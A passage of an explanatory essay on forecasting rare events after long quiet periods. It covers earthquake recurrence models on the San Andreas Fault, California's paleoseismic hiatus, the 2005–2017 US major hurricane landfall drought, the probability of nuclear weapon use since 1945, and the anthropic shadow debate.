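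Other collections of records agree that large earthquakes are irregular but disagree about how irregular:

- *Statistical Analysis of Paleoseismically Determined Earthquake Recurrence* finds no typical interval at all, and longest intervals more than five times the shortest. Even so, the hazard increases with time in most of its records, and only a minority look like a Poisson process.
- *Paleoseismic recurrence on the geometrically simple section of the Altyn Tagh Fault* compiles 35 sites around the world on faults that slip sideways, as the San Andreas does. The mean coefficient of variation is 0.69. The Altyn Tagh Fault in Tibet comes out at 0.67, although it is unusually straight there and ought to be regular.
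- Williams and Goodwin (2017), in *A New Approach to Statistical Analysis of Paleoseismic Data*, conclude that most large earthquakes in such records are fundamentally periodic.
- Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from 6,000 years of lake sediment in the Himalaya. A lake bed can record shaking from any fault nearby, however, so this is weaker evidence about single faults.

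A coefficient of variation of 0.69 is almost exactly the break-even value in the Brownian model. After a very long quiet period, the expected remaining wait would be 95% of the mean interval, about what it was just after the last earthquake. A Weibull distribution with nearly the same irregularity gives a different answer. With k = 1.5, its coefficient of variation is 0.68. If the mean interval is 100 years, the expected remaining wait after 200 quiet years is 50 years, and it keeps falling towards zero. In the Brownian model with the same mean and coefficient of variation, it is 69 years and rising towards 92.

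Fewer than one interval in ten lasts that long in either model, so a record of ten earthquakes is hardly enough to distinguish them. The trench records therefore support a remaining wait that falls for roughly the first mean interval. After that, the predicted wait depends on the choice of model.

Estimates for individual faults are also uncertain. Oskin (2026) compares two California faults that slip at about a centimetre a year and break every 170 to 200 years on average. Their coefficients of variation are 0.81 ± 0.15 and 0.58 ± 0.14. Under the Brownian model with a mean of 185 years, the expected remaining wait would eventually approach about 240 years on the first fault and 125 on the second. Yet the two coefficients differ by only slightly more than the uncertainty in their difference.

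### Faults that keep some of their strain

All of these models assume that each earthquake resets the strain on the fault. In 2025 an earthquake of about magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, broke nearly the same area as the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 1952. Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues estimate in *Breaking the Cycle* that the fault slipped by more than 9 metres over a broad region. The plates had converged by only about 6 metres since 1952, which means that much of the strain released in 2025 must have built up before the 1952 earthquake.

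In *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory* (2022), Neely, Salditch and colleagues built a forecast around this possibility. They also object to any model in which the probability of an earthquake levels off or falls after the mean interval. Strain keeps building at a steady rate, so they consider it unrealistic for extra strain to make no difference or even make an earthquake less likely.

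In one model, the chance of an earthquake in a given year is proportional to the strain on the fault. Each quiet year raises the chance by the same small amount. An earthquake lowers it by a fixed amount, but never below zero. After an unusually long quiet period, one earthquake may not release all the strain, and another can follow soon. The forecast therefore depends on the order of past intervals as well as their lengths, unlike in a renewal process.

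They applied it to Pallett Creek, a site on the Mojave stretch of the San Andreas Fault, where large earthquakes come every 135 years on average. The longest interval in the record, 304 years, ended with an earthquake in 1812. The next interval was the shortest, ending 45 years later in 1857. In the model that fits the record best, an earthquake releases 175 years' worth of strain. If the fault had no strain at the start of that 304-year interval, it had 304 years' worth by 1812 and kept 129 after the earthquake. The yearly chance of another large earthquake was therefore about 1% the day after, and it had risen to 1.4% by 1857, when the next earthquake released the remaining strain.

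To see whether the fault-memory model would have helped at the time, Neely and colleagues fitted it and the other models only to earthquakes up to 1812. The fault-memory model gave a 41% probability of another earthquake within 45 years, compared with 27% for a Poisson process, 5% for a Weibull distribution, and 1% for both the lognormal distribution and the Brownian model.

This is a success, but on only one interval, and the researchers already knew that a short interval had followed the long one when they designed the test. The Poisson process, which has no memory, did nearly as well. Every model failed on the 304-year quiet period. The researchers acknowledge that standard measures of fit could not distinguish between the models on any of the dates they tried.

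The Poisson process gives a 20% chance of an earthquake in the 30 years from 2022, while the lognormal and Brownian models give 34%. The fault-memory forecast is practically the same as those two, but it rises to 39% by 2050 if no earthquake occurs before then, while they stay at 34% or 35%. The next table gives the remaining waits calculated from the fitted values.

| Model for Pallett Creek | Just after the 1857 earthquake | In 2026 | In 2126, if still quiet |
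|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | 135 years | 135 years | 135 years |
| Lognormal | 135 years | 67 years | 71 years |
| Brownian passage time | 135 years | 67 years | 67 years |
| Long-term fault memory | 140 years | 57 years | 41 years |

The answer to the 1989 question at Pallett Creek has been no for most of the time since 1857, unless the earthquakes form a Poisson process. The models disagree about the next century. In the lognormal model, the expected remaining wait reached its minimum around 2021 and has just begun to grow.

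Neely and colleagues' physical objection is weaker than it first appears. In the Brownian model, extra load always brings the fault closer to breaking. The hazard levels off because a long quiet is evidence that the load is lower than expected from the time elapsed. An extremely long quiet would put a forecaster using the fault-memory model in a similar position. Neely and colleagues concede that such a quiet could mean their estimates of the model's parameters are wrong, and revising those estimates would lengthen the expected wait, as it did at Parkfield.

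These estimates are themselves very uncertain. Parameter values that fit the record acceptably give probabilities from 15% to 45% for the 30 years from 2022, or from 20% to more than 80% under the Brownian model. The results also depend on the earthquake dates. Ellsworth and colleagues used an older set for Pallett Creek, with a mean interval of 146 years and an α of 0.97, which implies that the expected remaining wait would eventually reach 275 years. The newer dates, with a coefficient of variation of 0.54, reduce that to 79 years.

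### California's quiet century

The trench records are also puzzling when taken across the whole state. In *Where Have All the Paleoearthquakes Gone?*, Jackson (2014) looked at 31 sites on 13 California faults whose records are used in the official forecast. Allowing generously for earthquakes that break several sites at once, he estimated that an earthquake should break at least one of the sites about every 25 years. The most recent was in 1910. The 1918 earthquake that some counts treat as the last major one is not in this record. For a Poisson process with that rate, the chance of 104 years without an earthquake is between 1% and 2%. Jackson rejected luck as the explanation with 99% confidence.

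Scharer and Biasi (2019), in *The Current Unlikely Earthquake Hiatus at California’s Transform Boundary Paleoseismic Sites*, redid the calculation with 16 of the best-dated sites, which have mean intervals of 100 to 220 years. After removing earthquakes they might have counted twice, they put the chance of a quiet century at about 0.3%, which corresponds to an average of one earthquake every 17 years across the sites.

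If the quiet is just luck and the earthquakes form a Poisson process, the expected wait is still 17 to 25 years. If the faults are loading towards failure, the same luck means a shorter wait, because an unusual number of them are now late in their cycles. Jackson points out that regular loading also makes the quiet harder to explain, since so many faults should not all have run late together.

Jackson himself suggested that geologists had mistaken other disturbances of the ground for large earthquakes. Modern seismographs would expose such mistakes, which would explain why the record stops when seismographs come into use. The true rate would then be lower and the wait longer.

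*Some California faults may have longer recurrence intervals than thought* (Rochester, 2022) describes a later study by McPhillips that supports this only in part. McPhillips scored the evidence for each supposed earthquake at eight sites and found that the mean intervals were on average 16% longer than earlier estimates. Lengthening the intervals by 16% at all 16 of Scharer and Biasi's sites would raise the chance of a quiet century from 0.3% to about 0.7%. The intervals would have to be about two and a half times as long as first estimated to raise it to 10%.

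Clustering would also mean a longer wait for the next large earthquake, though probably shorter waits after that. Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2019), in *Can Earthquake Clustering Explain the Paleo-Event Hiatus in California?*, simulated the state's earthquakes with three models. A long quiet was most likely in the model where earthquakes can trigger others far away and long afterwards, in which 6% of centuries had at most one earthquake at the trench sites. This makes the quiet unusual rather than nearly impossible, but the 6% includes centuries with one earthquake as well as those with none. The process that produces clustering in regional catalogues may also operate among the largest earthquakes, but the evidence is thin.

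The case for a shorter wait received wide attention in June 2026. In *Cajon Pass and the southern San Andreas Fault System*, Burkhard, Smith-Konter and colleagues (2026) simulated stress on the southern San Andreas and San Jacinto faults over the past 1,000 years, using a history of large earthquakes reconstructed from geological evidence. They concentrated on Cajon Pass, northeast of Los Angeles, where the two faults meet. The table compares their stress estimates for 2025, in megapascals, with the stress on the same segments just before past earthquakes.

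| Segment | Stress in 2025 | Stress before past earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| San Andreas, Mojave South | 2.8 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| San Andreas, North San Bernardino | 1.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| San Jacinto, San Bernardino | 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.9 |

All three are above their past range. The lead author's university announced the result under the headline *San Andreas fault reaches highest stress level in 1,000 years*. The simulation also suggests that the two faults tend to break together when their stresses are similar, which would produce a larger earthquake. In *Chance of mega earthquake hitting California now at a 'historic high'*, Day (2026) told magazine readers that the faults were "overdue a release", but noted that the study doesn't predict when an earthquake will strike.

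These stress figures mostly reflect how long the fault has been quiet. The simulation assumes that each earthquake removes all the stress on the segments it breaks, so the stress today is roughly the loading rate multiplied by the time since the last rupture. North of Cajon Pass, stress builds at about 1.8 megapascals a century. Over the 168 years from 1857 to 2025, that comes to 3.0 megapascals, close to the 2.8 in the table. If earthquakes leave some strain behind, as at Kamchatka, the true stress could be higher.

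The estimate also depends heavily on the history of past ruptures. At the same rate, 304 years without a rupture at Pallett Creek would have raised the stress on the Mojave stretch to about 5.5 megapascals by 1812, twice the highest past value in the table. The history that Burkhard and colleagues adopted must therefore include other earthquakes that relieved stress on that stretch during those years. Stein, who calls the paper well reasoned, considers the extent of past ruptures much less certain than their dates.

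The past stress ranges don't mark a breaking point either. Earthquakes on the Mojave South segment began at stresses from 1.2 to 2.7 megapascals, and all three segments have now exceeded their previous highest values without breaking. Stein notes that an earlier quiet period in the simulation lasted about 140 years, from 1329 to 1469, and that today's high stress could persist for decades.

High stress is a good reason to expect a shorter wait now than just after the 1857 earthquake. It is less clear whether the wait is still getting shorter. In 1992, the time since that earthquake passed the mean interval between earthquakes at Pallett Creek. Since then, the expected remaining wait has fallen from 66 to 57 years in the fault-memory model, but has changed by less than two years in the lognormal and Brownian models.

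## Forecasting a rare event after a long quiet period

The models for Pallett Creek disagree about the next century, and the record is too short to choose between them. Most forecasts of rare events are like this, but a forecaster still has to give a number. The results so far suggest the following procedure:

1. Define the event and the start of the clock before looking at how long the quiet has lasted. A small change to either can create a quiet period or remove one.
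2. Ask what happens between events. If something builds up or wears out, the hazard probably rises. If weak units fail early, it falls. Also ask whether an event resets the process or changes it, as an overhaul did on one of the jets.
3. Count the past events, including those from similar cases that plausibly share the same rate.
4. Include the open interval, as time without an event.
5. Average over the models and parameter values that are still plausible, giving more weight to those under which the whole record, silence included, was more probable.
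6. Report a window probability and a median instead of a mean.

Steps 1 and 3 interact when the observation period starts with an event. For example, Sevilla and Erdil found three recorded pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, the earliest being the Antonine Plague, which began around AD 165. If the record starts there only because that is the first known case, it was certain to begin with a pandemic, so the first one is not evidence about the rate and should not be counted. With the 1/λ prior, the other two pandemics in about 1,860 years give a 10% chance of another within a century. Counting all three would give 15%.

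The mean wait can depend on possibilities that hardly affect any decision. Suppose a volcano erupts at random every 50 years on average, but has a 1% chance of being extinct. That small chance makes the expected wait infinite, yet the median rises only from 34.7 to 35.2 years, and the chance of an eruption within ten years drops from 18.1% to 17.9%.

### Averaging a regular and a random model

Suppose a forecaster gives two models of a process equal weight just after an event. In one model, the intervals between events are nearly regular, following a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 years and a spread σ of 0.2. The other is a Poisson process with a mean interval of 20 years.

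After 20 quiet years, the probability of so long a silence is 50% under the near-regular model and 37% under the Poisson process. The near-regular model's weight is therefore 0.50/(0.50 + 0.37), or 58%. It gives a 74% chance of an event in the next five years, while the Poisson process gives 22%, as it always does. The averaged forecast is

0.58 × 74% + 0.42 × 22% = 52%.

After 30 quiet years, the near-regular model gives an even higher chance, 88%. But its weight has dropped to 9%, because a quiet period that long had only a 2% probability under that model, against 22% under the Poisson process. The averaged forecast is now 28%.

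| Quiet years | Weight of near-regular model | Its five-year probability | Averaged five-year probability | Median remaining wait | Expected remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 11% | 18.9 years | 20.2 years |
| 10 | 62% | 7% | 13% | 10.6 years | 14.0 years |
| 20 | 58% | 74% | 52% | 4.7 years | 10.6 years |
| 25 | 32% | 84% | 42% | 7.1 years | 14.6 years |
| 30 | 9% | 88% | 28% | 12.1 years | 18.5 years |
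| 40 | 0.2% | 91% | 22% | 13.8 years | 20.0 years |

Neither model has a falling hazard between years 20 and 30. If the forecaster had kept the weights from year 20, the five-year probability would have risen to 60% by year 30. Instead, the probability falls because the continued quiet is strong evidence against the near-regular model. The arithmetic is the same as for a pool of machines whose hazard falls even though every machine wears out, but here the forecaster is weighting two models of a single process.

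Starting weights affect the size of the fall. A forecaster who began 90% sure of the near-regular model would go from 70% after 20 quiet years to 53% after 30. Past events usually have more influence than the starting weights. Three earlier intervals of 20 years each would favour the near-regular model by about 160 to 1, so after 30 quiet years the forecast would still be 84%. It would drop to 38% only after 40. (This assumes that the forecaster knew the median and the spread beforehand. If they had estimated both from those three intervals, the evidence for regularity would be much weaker.)

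### The hurricane drought

A major hurricane has sustained winds of at least 111 miles per hour, which makes it Category 3 or higher. After Hurricane Wilma struck Florida on October 24, 2005, eleven full seasons passed before another major hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. That hurricane was Harvey, which reached Texas on August 25, 2017, according to *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* (2024), a list from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

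In 2015, when the drought in major hurricane landfalls had lasted nine seasons, Timothy Hall of NASA and Kelly Hereid, who worked for a company that insures insurers, published an estimate of how unusual it was. *Lucky break kept major hurricanes offshore since 2005* (O'Hanlon, 2015) describes their method. Hall and Hereid simulated the years 1950 to 2012 a thousand times, using the known sea temperatures and the state of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that makes it harder for Atlantic hurricanes to form. In the simulations, a nine-year drought came once in 177 years on average. The chance of at least one major landfall was 39% a year, however long the drought had lasted.

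If Hall was right, the expected wait was 1/0.39, or about 2.6 seasons, whether the drought had lasted one season or nine. The nine-year drought went on for at least two more seasons, which was not very surprising, since the chance of that was 0.61², or 37%.

The simulated figure of 177 years suggests that quiet years bunch together slightly. If every year had the same independent 39% chance, the mean wait for nine quiet years in a row would be about 217 years. The simulated droughts are probably more common because the odds vary with the state of the oceans.

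A forecaster who doesn't know the rate should still learn a little from the quiet period. The National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S.* counts 63 major hurricanes from 1901 to 2010, and NOAA's list shows none after 2005. With the 1/λ prior, 63 events in 105 years give a 45% chance of at least one in the next year. Adding the 11 quiet seasons lowers this to 42%. Both figures are above Hall and Hereid's 39%, at least partly because landfalls bunch within seasons, as in 2005, when four of the 63 occurred.

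Other researchers doubted that the drought was only luck. Klotzbach and McNoldy suggested that a recurring area of low pressure near the East Coast had pushed some storms away (HeraldNet, *Major hurricane hasn't hit the U.S. in more than a decade*). If such a pattern lasts for years, a long drought is evidence that it is still in place, and the chance of a landfall next season is lower than usual. Truchelut and Staehling (2018), in *Energetic Perspectives on U.S. Tropical Cyclone Activity*, found that the energy of tropical cyclones over the country from 2006 to 2016 was less than 60% of its long-run average, and that its share of the Atlantic total was the lowest in their series. This fits a lasting pattern, but the figure is low partly because these years stand out for having no major hurricane come ashore.

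Six of the seven seasons from 2018 to 2024 had at least one major landfall, but 2025 had none. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, had weakened to Category 2 when it reached Florida. If each year had an independent 39% chance of a major landfall, the probability of six or more such seasons in nine would be about 9%. The busy years after the drought are therefore only a hint that active and quiet spells exist.

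A forecaster can learn more from current conditions than from the length of a quiet period. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the agency predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026 months in advance, and the Atlantic then had one hurricane instead of the usual seven.

The drought also depends on how the event is defined. Hart, Chavas and Guishard (2016), in *The Arbitrary Definition of the Current Atlantic Major Hurricane Landfall Drought*, note that wind speed estimates are uncertain by about 10 knots, while the official threshold is 96 knots. Raising the threshold to 105 knots produces a previously unnoticed 11-year drought from 1993 to 2003. Central pressure is a more reliable measure of a storm's strength at landfall. Defining the event by a pressure below 960 hectopascals eliminates the post-2005 drought, because Irene in 2011 and Sandy in 2012 both qualify. Sandy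 cost $88 billion, so an insurer or a city would do better to forecast damaging storms than Category 3 winds.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The bombing of Nagasaki starts the clock and so doesn't count as an event, which leaves no events in 81 years. With a uniform prior on the rate, the probability of at least one use in the next ten years is

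1 − 81/91 = 11%.

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice, proportional to 1/√λ, which gives the same forecast whether the forecaster describes the process by its rate or by its mean interval. It puts more weight on low rates, and the probability becomes

1 − √(81/91) = 6%.

The median remaining wait is 81 years with the uniform prior and 243 with the Jeffreys prior. The mean is infinite with both. The 81 quiet years can't show which prior is better, because they are only weak evidence for one low rate over another. Their probability is 92% if the true rate is 0.1% a year and 44% if it is 1%, so they favor the lower rate by only about two to one, even though the rates differ tenfold. They are strong evidence only against much higher rates, such as 5% a year, at which their probability is less than 2%.

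The calculation also treats all 81 years as alike. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, and it was using them to end a world war. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* is about war between nuclear powers and counts from 1955, by which time both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear arsenals. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of the risk over the 66 years he considers. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come.

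A forecaster might respond to changed conditions by discarding the older years. Starting at the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up, leaves 35 quiet years, and the uniform prior then gives a 22% chance of use in the next ten. The forecast doubles because evidence was discarded, and it would double even if the world had become safer. It is better to give the older years less weight, or to estimate how much more or less dangerous the present is and adjust the rate.

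Counting near misses barely changes the forecast. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, or about 0.8 a year over the 73 years to 2018. None led to war, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at 1/62. Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year, almost the same as the 1 in 73 that comes from the quiet period alone. A longer list would raise the estimated frequency of incidents but lower the estimated chance that each one leads to war, and the two effects would nearly cancel. *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, notes that there have been a great many incidents but that they rarely escalate, because calm judgment tends to prevail.

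Near misses change the forecast when there is separate evidence of how close each one came. Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been bursting at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. An engineer could have combined these figures with data from other aircraft on how likely leaking fuel was to catch fire and how likely a fire was to bring the plane down, and so estimated the risk before any Concorde had crashed.

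For nuclear war the later steps are much harder to estimate. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. One such crisis in 81 years adds between 0.4% and 0.6% a year to the average risk. In another case, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo. Hellman thinks a 25% chance of use would be a reasonable estimate, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Both estimates are judgements about events that happened once. Chatham House, the London policity institute, points out that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol, which is hard to turn into a frequency.

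Hellman concludes that the risk of a major nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year. That implies about a 10% chance in ten years, close to the result with the uniform prior. Any rate far above 1% would make the long period without a nuclear war unlikely, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. *What Are the Odds* (2018) uses Bayesian methods to combine three routes to nuclear war and also gets a high overall probability. But CRASSH cites an earlier estimate by Hellman of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for war through a crisis like the Cuban one. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, so the difference between 6% and 11% is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk.

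### When silence is weak evidence

A record may show a quiet period because nobody was there to see the events. The National Hurricane Center warns that its counts before 1901 are too low because few people lived along parts of the coast. It lists one major hurricane from 1861 to 1870, and O'Hanlon gives 1861 to 1868 as the previous record drought. That drought may be partly due to hurricanes that nobody recorded.

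A forecaster who knows what share of events the record would have caught can easily correct for the missing ones. If events follow a Poisson process with rate λ and the record catches a share d of them, the probability of recording none in time t is e^(−λdt). A century with no recorded events, in a record that would catch half of them, therefore provides only as much evidence as 50 years with none in a complete record.

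A long quiet period can also be misleading when it is the reason a fault was chosen for study. Suppose twenty faults each break at random, once every 20 years on average. The longest current silence among them will average about 72 years. A seismologist who picks that fault and ignores the others will conclude that it is unusually slow, although it is exactly like the rest. The seismologist can avoid this error by estimating the rate from all twenty faults, then considering how much evidence the silence on this one adds.

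Using only data from the quiet period similarly distorts the forecast. A forecaster who used a uniform prior and only the 11 quiet hurricane seasons from 2006 to 2016 would have estimated the chance of a major landfall in 2017 at 1/12, or 8%. The estimate from the record since 1901 is 42%.

Some catastrophes would leave no one to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was from hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. In their example, each million years has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. The chance of no eruption is 50%, and the chance of an eruption that people survive is 5%. People alive at the end of the period therefore have a 5/55, or 1 in 11, chance of having an eruption in their past. If they took that as the chance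 of an eruption, they would underestimate the true 50% by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors should also consider how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were that common. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

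pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ.

The factor qᵏ doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect the comparison between values of p. The best estimate is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be for coin tosses.

As an example of the cancellation, suppose the record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, and compare p = 1/2 with p = 1/11, keeping q at 10%. Among histories that people survive, a record with two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if p is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if p is 1/11. Together, these ratios favour 1/11 by about 5,150 to 1, the same as if we were estimating a coin's chance of heads and had seen two heads in 22 tosses.

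The main question is whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet had no benefit. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100 on the diet, he would have learned a lot. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the group chosen for having reached 100.

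Thomas thinks this is a mistake, and imagines a Martian observer of the Earth who would still be there if an eruption had killed every human. She can count the Earth's survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. A human with the same geological record has the same evidence about eruptions, so the two should reach the same estimate.

Thomas expects some readers to object that a theory of chance should account for how many observers each history contains. That dispute is unresolved, but Thomas seems to have the better argument about the estimate itself. Ćirković and colleagues give a general formula for a series of disasters that also has the chance of survival as a separate factor, so their formula leads to the observed frequency.

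The question hardly applies to nuclear weapons, since most of the ways someone could have used one since 1945 would have left plenty of people to record it. Ćirković and colleagues also mention a more ordinary problem, that erosion removes the traces of old impacts and eruptions. That does bias the count, and Thomas's argument doesn't remove the bias.

### Overdue events and false security

Someone who calls an event overdue is treating the mean interval as a deadline. This is reasonable when the intervals are known to be regular and the quiet period is not yet long enough to cast doubt on their regularity. In the averaged example, a forecaster would have been right to worry more after 20 quiet years than after ten, but wrong to keep worrying more each year until the 30th. During the hurricane drought, there was never a good reason to call a landfall overdue, because nothing builds up from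 season to season that eventually forces a major hurricane ashore.

The opposite mistake is to relax because nothing has happened. O'Hanlon reports that during the drought many people thought high premiums for wind damage were no longer justified. Reinsurers felt pressure to cut rates because small new competitors were offering lower ones. Hurricane Hermine devastated the Florida village of Cedar Key in 2016 but was too weak to end the drought (Akpan, 2016, *3 reasons why America's 'major hurricane drought' is misleading*). Harvey ended the drought, and a second major hurricane, Irma, struck Florida 16 days later.

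The decision to buy protection should depend on the probability of an event while the protection lasts, which can rise even as the expected wait grows. Suppose a town can buy protection that lasts five years, prevents all the damage from one event, and costs a fifth of that damage. If we ignore the chance of a second event, the protection is worth buying when the five-year probability is above 20%. In the averaged example, that probability is 13% after ten quiet years and 28% after 30, while the expected remaining wait grows from 14.0 to 18.5 years. The town should therefore buy the protection after 30 quiet years but not after ten.

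The expected wait and the five-year probability can rise together, much as the expected wait and the hazard did in the harvester example, because the length of a very long wait raises the mean but doesn't affect the five-year probability. Even when the probability falls, it may not fall enough to change the decision. After 30 quiet years, the town's five-year probability is little more than half what it was after 20, but the protection is still worth buying.

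The potential damage can also grow during a quiet period. Artemis, an insurance news site, noted during the drought that property values were rising and people were moving to the coast, so even a Category 1 storm could cause large losses. The 11 quiet seasons lowered the estimated yearly chance of a major landfall from 45% to 42%. If the total value of property in the path of such storms grew by 10% over the same period, the expected yearly loss rose.

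For the gravest risks, a low probability in each year can still be too high. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes the point that even a very low annual probability, if it never decreases, makes the event nearly certain over enough years. At Hellman's 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war during the 85-year lifetime of a child born today is 57%. A forecaster who lowers the estimated rate with each quiet year gets a smaller figure, though it is still not reassuring. After 81 quiet years, the chance of at least one use of a nuclear weapon in the next 85 is 51% with the uniform prior and 30% with the Jeffreys prior.
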